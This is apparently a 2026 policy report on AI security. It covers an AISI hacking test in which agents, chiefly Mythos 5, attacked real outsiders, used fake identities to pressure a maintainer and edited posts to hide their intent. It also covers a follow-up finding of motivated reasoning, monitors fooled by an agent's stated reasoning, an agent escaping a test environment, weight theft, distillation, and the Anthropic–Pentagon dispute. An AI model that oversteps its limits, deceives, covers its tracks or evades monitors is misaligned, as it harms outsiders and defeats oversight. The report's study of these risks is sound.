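Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. AISI reported in October that this worked well for open protein models, with little damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. The institute also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The better agents can do this, the less a login requirement on the original tool delays misuse.

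### AI that acts against its instructions

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks. It deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

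In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used fake identities it had created to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

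Ordinary precautions stopped this. The maintainer refused the code. General security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff shut down the runs within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI was not monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had made the behaviour more likely because some prompts wrongly led the agents to think the exercise had no permitted solution, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

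The follow-up in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the incident without internet access and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 replays, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

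They call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they recorded supported carrying on.

The team then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and the other six in 8 per cent or fewer. Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, so the results may overstate their improvement. Astra's result is also doubtful, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

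### Using AI to watch AI

The main argument for using AI to monitor AI is that there is too much activity for people to review. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need almost 400 working years to read them all. AI agents also act at any hour and much faster than people, so a human reviewer will often be too late to prevent damage.

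The objection to using AI to monitor AI is that the monitor may have the same flaws as the system it watches. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions and one monitor misses 100. If a second monitor also misses a tenth, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only about 10 actions get past both. If the two monitors were trained similarly and make the same mistakes, all 100 get past, and the second monitor makes people more confident without catching anything more.

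There is already some evidence of this danger. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor can fail this way without sharing a flaw with the model it checks, if it accepts that model's stated reasoning. An earlier search by AI agents had also overlooked a set of Anthropic's transcripts, and a fourth break-in was discovered only when the company was gathering files to share with METR.

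Defenders can reduce the risk by using monitors from different developers and judging an agent by its actions instead of the reasons it gives. A rule that blocks Tor works no matter how persuasive the agent is. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves, and the institute is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. AI is needed to search the records, but access limits should probably be the main way to contain an agent, because they still hold when every model makes the same mistake.

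### What could a military add?

Drone defence is the easiest of the three cases. Armed forces know how attacking drones fly, and they have radars, interceptors and, at least in war, the legal authority to use them.

In an epidemic, the armed forces could move supplies, set up hospitals and use their laboratories, while intelligence agencies look for foreign weapons programmes. But public health agencies and private companies would do most of the screening, filtering and vaccinating. Foreign scientists may also hesitate to share samples with an army they suspect of wanting them for weapons.

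A company can usually stop an AI agent running on its own servers more easily than anyone else can. Military hackers would be more useful if the agent had copied itself to computers abroad whose owners couldn't or wouldn't shut them down. The practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats, and armed forces practise responding quickly. The practitioners also agreed that the government lacks enough independent capacity to test AI systems. The Pentagon therefore has no working testing system to lend civilians and has to build one for its own agents, which will run on networks where a mistake could do serious harm.

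### Developing protective technologies first

If some technologies mainly protect people and others mainly threaten them, governments and companies could try to develop the protective ones sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as part of what he called differential technological development, which also includes slowing down dangerous technologies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea, defensive acceleration, in 2023. He puts more weight on building defences quickly and prefers ones that don't concentrate power in a single authority.

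One advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't require stopping or slowing AI research. A government could pay for air filters, DNA screening and software repairs before the threats arrive. Markets tend to underfund these defences because a company that installs excellent ventilation pays the whole bill, while its neighbours also catch fewer infections.

Critics reply that defensive tools can also be used to attack. A model that finds security flaws so they can be fixed can also find them for attackers, and research into how a virus might evade a vaccine could help someone make one that does. A monitor built to watch AI agents could be used to watch employees. Governments also have an incentive to describe what they want to build as defensive.

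Supporters can answer that some tools are far more useful to an attacker than others. An interceptor, for example, is much easier to hurt people with than an air filter. Funders should therefore ask what an attacker could do with a tool, and whether its limits would still hold, before they accept that it is defensive. For tools that help both sides, supporters can propose giving them to defenders first. That reply is weaker, because defenders' head start with Mythos Preview ended before they had fixed many of the flaws it found.

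## What can the state do for AI security that companies cannot?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but that head start depended on nobody stealing the model. The government can help prevent such theft and test models against threats it keeps secret, all without building weapons or owning a company. Supporters of this role make four arguments: companies don't bear the full harm of a disaster, can't keep out foreign spies on their own, lack classified knowledge, and don't answer to voters. The arguments about spies and classified knowledge are the strongest. The argument about harm is sound, but it supports safety rules more than a role for security agencies. The argument about voters is weak as long as the government hides its own testing rules.

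### Who pays for a disaster?

Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. The owners of a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is at most $100 million. If delaying the release would remove the risk but cost the company $300 million, the public would gain from the delay and the owners would lose.

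Competition adds to the pressure. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers point out that the leading developers' safety commitments are voluntary and become more burdensome to keep as models become more dangerous. One of their examples is Google, which agreed at a 2024 summit to report publicly on what its systems could do. About a year later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and took three weeks to publish even a brief description of the model.

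Companies have a reason to be careful, because a disaster would hurt their industry too. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but after it and Chernobyl, US approvals of new reactors stopped for more than 30 years. The halt hurt every reactor builder, including the careful ones. An AI developer that cuts corners keeps all the extra sales but bears only part of the backlash. Stricter liability or compulsory insurance could correct much of this without involving a security agency.

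### How companies protect model weights

Thieves who copy a model's weights can run the model without the developer watching, and can remove its safeguards with further training. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that foreign spies could probably sabotage a model by giving it hidden behaviours. He wrote the paper for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump.

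The usual way to measure protection comes from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should stop:

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
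| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same hackers when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company starts protecting a model's weights by limiting how many places hold them and how many people can reach them. It encrypts its stored copies and decrypts them only on the machines that run the model. It can also cap how fast data leaves those machines. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of ten gigabits a second could copy them in about 13 minutes. A cap of one megabyte a second would extend that to almost 12 days, giving the company a good chance of noticing. A busy service would need a higher cap, but it can still be fairly low because text answers are tiny compared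 with the weights.

Thieves have other ways in. The RAND team counted 38 methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired and tampering with suppliers' equipment. The state can help against these in ways that companies can't buy. A company can check an applicant's references, but an intelligence agency may have intercepted messages from the foreign spy service that sent the applicant. The FBI can also investigate and arrest people.

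Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to guess. Mahmood writes that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best models, which would put them all below SL5 and probably below SL4. He gives no evidence for individual companies, but the claim is plausible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for the top level, came out in a first version only in 2026.

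Governments lose secrets too. In November 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a breach at the intelligence agencies, though a source said it didn't affect classified systems. Agencies protect their most sensitive networks largely by cutting them off from the internet. A company can't do that with a model that millions of customers use, so the state's methods will probably work best for unreleased models, which far fewer people need to access.

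Preventing the theft of a model's weights may delay a rival by only a few months. Mahmood himself says that open-weight models take an average of three months to catch up with the frontier, and AISI estimates four to seven months for hacking ability. Rivals can also steal ideas instead of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that training methods are harder to protect, because someone can pass one on in a brief conversation. A company that stopped its researchers from talking to each other would slow its own work.

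### Distillation by foreign laboratories

A foreign laboratory can distill an American model without breaking in. It writes a large set of questions, such as hard programming problems, and submits them through ordinary customer accounts. It picks out the good answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model might comply with requests that the original would refuse, because the laboratory chooses which answers to copy. But the laboratory still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

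In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't be unusual for a business customer, so investigators have to find what links the accounts, such as shared payment details or very similar questions.

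Each company sees only its own accounts, so sharing threat intelligence would make it easier to link accounts that the same customers hold at different companies. If Anthropic shared the payment details and internet addresses it had found, OpenAI and Google could look for those customers on their own services. The NSA might be able to identify who really controls a foreign firm that resells access.

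This would make distillation slower and more expensive, but probably wouldn't stop it. A laboratory can open new accounts or buy through another reseller, and a company that blocks too aggressively will cut off real customers. Sharing customer data between competitors also raises privacy and antitrust concerns, which clear government rules could reduce.

### Secrets that only the state holds

Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. Since early 2024, Anthropic has assessed its models for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal (Egan et al.).

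A company could hire former weapons scientists, but they cannot legally share classified knowledge with colleagues who lack clearance. This restriction matters less in biology, where published research contains much of the dangerous knowledge and many of the best experts work outside government. The state's main advantage there is its knowledge of foreign weapons programmes. In cyber security, the state benefits from the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, but large technology companies see attacks on their own customers that the agency may miss.

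An agency can use its secrets without revealing them. It might tell a company only that a model failed, or supply a list of warning signs to filter for. But the company can't check a classified verdict, even one that costs it months of sales.

### Is the state more accountable than a company?

A commentary in Fortune (April 2026) objected that the Pentagon buys access to AI but doesn't control it, which leaves a few unaccountable companies in charge of training and testing. Voters can remove a president, Congress can demand documents, and courts can strike down unlawful orders, whereas a company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders.

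But the public can judge officials only on what it can find out. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the August testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Supporters of a state role can reply that Congress could order government offices to publish their test results, with the secret parts going to the congressional intelligence committees. That would help considerably, but for now outsiders can more easily check a company that publishes its results than a government office that doesn't.

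### What government testing has achieved

The main civilian tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

In September 2025, OpenAI reported one of CAISI's clearest public successes, the discovery of two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack combining them could take control of the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

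The public has learned much less since then. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre's joint assessment with AISI of China's Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the order may have had exceptions. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

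Meanwhile, the need for testing had become more obvious. By the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House's voluntary tests, ready by early August, measure how well a model can hack, but the July disclosures also involved models hacking outsiders when they weren't supposed to.

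The talks between the White House and the companies were confidential. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while technology companies proposed ideas that would keep federal contracts coming. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). No public evidence shows whether the tests have delayed or changed a release.

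### Should civilians or intelligence agencies do the testing?

CAISI and the NSA have nearly opposite strengths:

| | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Has tested models with several developers, but has a tiny staff | Knows hacking and foreign hackers very well |
| Secrecy | Could publish most results, but has stopped | Can protect classified tests, but outsiders can't check them |
| Independence | Belongs to the Commerce Department, with growing White House control | Belongs to the Pentagon, which buys the models |
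| Conflict of interest | Its department promotes American AI companies | It looks for software flaws to use in its own operations |

The NSA has a more serious conflict of interest than CAISI does. When the NSA tests a model, it learns how it could use the model in its own attacks, which gives it a reason to want that ability left intact. CAISI might be reluctant to fail an American company's product, but it has no hacking operations of its own.

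The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. This would help, but many of these centres depend on Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the military.

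A sensible arrangement would have CAISI run the tests and publish a summary of the results, while the NSA and the nuclear agency handle the parts that require secrets. The administration has been moving away from this. In October it planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason.

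That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar". In late November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would also temporarily run the National Cyber Director's office. If the October plan still holds, civilian testers would report partly to the head of US intelligence. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director before deciding that a model is covered, and that would be Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies.

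### How much should the state require?

Support for a state role crosses party lines. Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden, warned in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026) that AI would overwhelm a slow and distracted government unless it changed course. They recommended mandatory safety audits of frontier models and tighter export controls on advanced chips, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

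Egan and colleagues at CNAS want Congress to fund CAISI properly and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. They would keep testing voluntary for now, but want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case the voluntary system fails.

AFPI's Mahmood rejects what he calls "safetyism" and wants fewer regulations on AI infrastructure, but he wants government agencies to test frontier models independently. He puts more weight on keeping AI from adversaries. His strategy goes well beyond protecting American companies and includes ways to track and potentially disable foreign projects that develop dangerous abilities.

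Those who think light rules are enough argue that developers understand their models best and can fix them fastest. OpenAI's one-day repair supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic also both disclosed their models' break-ins. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has warned that broad overregulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation.

Critics of regulation often point to Europe. Egan and colleagues report that European organisations contributed to almost a fifth of notable AI models in 2021, but only 5.2 per cent in 2024. The EU's AI Act can't explain most of that fall, because it didn't come into force until August 2024. Older European laws may have contributed.

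The Trump administration's accord of 29 September is close to the light-rules position. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Its voluntary standards include independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu summed up the message to companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

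Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). This could work if the government can overrule the body. The Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton's former agency, supervises a similar regulator for American stockbrokers. An AI version could run audits and hold every member to the same rules, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners. It would still need the intelligence agencies to warn its members about spies, and the nuclear agency to run any test involving weapons secrets.

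## Who decides how the military may use a company's AI?

With most weapons, the military's right to decide how to fight rarely conflicts with a company's right to decide what to sell, because the seller has little say after delivery. These rights did conflict in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to sell its Claude models for two uses and the Pentagon refused to accept any limit beyond the law. Either side could have ended the contract, but the Pentagon went further and declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on whether it could legally do so.

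### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning attacks by fully autonomous weapons.

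The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

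An incident that month made things worse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports said the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

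Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

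On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The next day, US forces started bombing Iran while Claude was still running in the Maven targeting system.

Hegseth signed the paperwork afterwards, on 3 March. It was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. According to Lawfare, no American company was known to have received one before. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael had written on 2 March that the company was "an unacceptable national security threat", but on 4 March he told Amodei in an email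 about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, heard the first. Challenges under the second law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which issued its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

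| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The feared act | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
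| Court | San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin set aside the first designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. She found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk, that the government should have heard the company first, and that it had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. Her best evidence for the last finding was a memo in the government's files, in which Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" statements to the press as a reason the risk had grown. The two limits had been in place for two years without any official calling them a security risk.

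The D.C. Circuit first sided with the Pentagon in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, MeriTalk reported. (Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.)

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. But it gave the verbs in the 2018 law their ordinary dictionary meanings, so "manipulate" meant to control skilfully and "deny" meant to decline to allow. On that reading, Anthropic could manipulate Claude in a way that denies the Pentagon a function, because it shapes what Claude will and won't do. The company's good intentions made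 no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority also pointed out that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because in the 2025 case the government cited to Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

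The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The judges accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude. They also held that Anthropic had received a fair hearing, although it came after the exclusion. Hegseth had considered its objections and rejected them on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that verbs such as "sabotage" show that the manipulation Congress had in mind was "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes this passage. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court. Anthropic had done nothing deceptive, since it wrote its limits into the contract. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have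 to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority has two good arguments from the law's wording. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But the majority's reading is far too broad. Nearly every software company controls how its product works, and many license it for a set number of users. If openly enforcing such a limit counts as manipulation, most of the Pentagon's software suppliers are potential security risks. Henderson's reading avoids this problem, and Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the records of congressional debates also support a narrower meaning.

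The difference between the two laws doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin was more concerned with the company's public criticism during the negotiations. Each explanation fits part of what happened. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, since Hegseth had required every supplier to accept the term. But it doesn't explain why he tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, or why he accused the company of "arrogance" as he did so.

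On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects them to agree, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label stands in the meantime, but it restricts much less than Hegseth announced in February. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised in April that contractors couldn't use Claude for covered Pentagon work but could still do other business with Anthropic.

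### The government's argument

The case for letting the Pentagon decide starts with democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress controls the money, and officers obey a chain of command that leads back to elected leaders, but nobody elected Amodei. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks of a new weapon technology. People who share Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons have reason to take this argument seriously, because they may dislike the next company's views. For example, a supplier with large sales in China might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan.

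Another argument against company limits is that they can be impractical. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic offered to allow exceptions to one of its limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. An airbase that detects drones 20 seconds away doesn't have time to make that call. Having several suppliers with different limits would be worse, because officers would need to know which model each tool used before they could rely on it.

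These are good reasons not to buy a model that comes with limits, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The additional penalty is harder to justify. The government's best answer is that cancelling only its own contract would have left Claude in other companies' products, including Maven, while the designation removes it from those too. But the Pentagon could have required its contractors to supply AI without such limits. Lin found nothing in the government's files about what milder measures it had considered.

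Lin also thought it contradictory for the government to call Anthropic a threat while pursuing a contract with it and discussing its Mythos model. This is less contradictory than it seems, because a military can badly want a tool and still fear depending on its maker, and the dependence grows with the tool's usefulness. Pursuing a contract is harder to reconcile with Michael's claim that the company was hostile, since a sensible buyer wouldn't seek a new contract with a company it expected to sabotage its work.

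### The company's argument

Anthropic defended its limits partly on technical grounds. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the limits reflected what the company knew about how its models fail. A developer has usually seen more of those failures than any customer, but the Pentagon knows more about the weapon and the battlefield, and it can run its own tests. The technical argument therefore supports a clear warning and a refusal to sell for that purpose until the model improves, but not a permanent ban.

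Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that the law hasn't caught up. If he is right, better models make the problem worse, so this argument doesn't depend on the model being unreliable. He also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic could also argue that a seller may turn down work. Google left the Maven project in 2018, and the Pentagon didn't declare the company a danger to the country. The comparison doesn't entirely favour Anthropic, because it wanted to stay on its own terms rather than leave. A company whose model runs inside a system used in combat has more influence over the military than one that has left. Still, Amodei's offers to help with a transition suggest that the Pentagon could have parted with Anthropic as smoothly as it did with Google.

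### How a model differs from a missile

A missile manufacturer tells the buyer how far the missile flies and at what temperatures it works. A commander can still fire it beyond those limits, though it may miss, and the manufacturer has no say over the target. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was partly this kind of operating limit, but the contract forbade the military to exceed it.

Suppliers keep some power after an ordinary sale. Manufacturers of aircraft and vehicles have often kept the technical data that the armed forces need for repairs, and software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products. The Pentagon knew that AI would raise similar problems. In August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems, and within five months it was in dispute with Anthropic, as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts.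 Anthropic's terms were unusual because they governed the conduct of military operations.

A model can also refuse an order, which a missile can't. How much control the developer has over this depends on where the model runs:

1. On the developer's own servers, the company can monitor requests, block them or switch the model off.
2. On machines that the Pentagon or its contractor controls, the copy is static. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down.
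3. In a new version, the developer can train the model to refuse different things, and the customer finds out only by testing it.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from this claim, and the D.C. Circuit majority relied instead on the risk that new versions would bring unwanted changes, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That is a fair point, because a military that kept its 2026 model would soon fall behind. But the Pentagon evaluates each new Claude model before approving it. If it rejected one, it could keep using the old model while it looked for another supplier.

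Testing might miss a hidden behaviour, particularly since the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI faster than its capacity to evaluate it. But this risk applies to every developer. All the main ones train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, so the company's signature would not have removed the risk.

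The two disputed limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the military's copies of Claude, so they couldn't have stopped the model in the middle of a battle. If Claude had refused an order, it would have been because of its training, which an "any lawful use" clause wouldn't change. A contract that addressed the Pentagon's real worry would list the tasks the model must perform, require notice of changes in what it refuses, and let the military keep running an approved version. The supplier clause in NSPM-11 partly does this by requiring approval for material changes.

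### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and barred the models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the company added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

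OpenAI's written limit on autonomous weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's because it forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids. But OpenAI may have more practical control, because it runs its model in the cloud, where it can see a problem and intervene. Anthropic couldn't enforce its stricter terms on classified networks. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier could interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement looks riskier than the Anthropic arrangement it rejected.

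Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems in February without similar conditions. Google reportedly agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose". Its contract reportedly says the models are not meant for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Because several strong models are on the market, one company's refusal limits what the military can do only until it changes suppliers.

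Some employees objected to what their companies had accepted. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in February urging their employers to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement. Employees of both companies filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, their competitor. In San Francisco, 38 people working in AI told Lin that the government's penalties would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers.

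These protests achieved less than the ones over Maven in 2018. They probably contributed to OpenAI's change of wording, but by the end of August the military was using both companies' models on GenAI.mil. Employees have the most influence when their skills are scarce and no rival company is ready to take the contract, but by 2026 the Pentagon had several companies ready to do so.

### Is "lawful" a sufficient limit?

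A company that agrees to "any lawful use" of its AI accepts limits that the Pentagon can loosen later, or that don't yet cover what the technology makes possible. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, or waive in urgent cases. Congress passed many of the relevant surveillance laws before one AI model could analyse records about millions of people.

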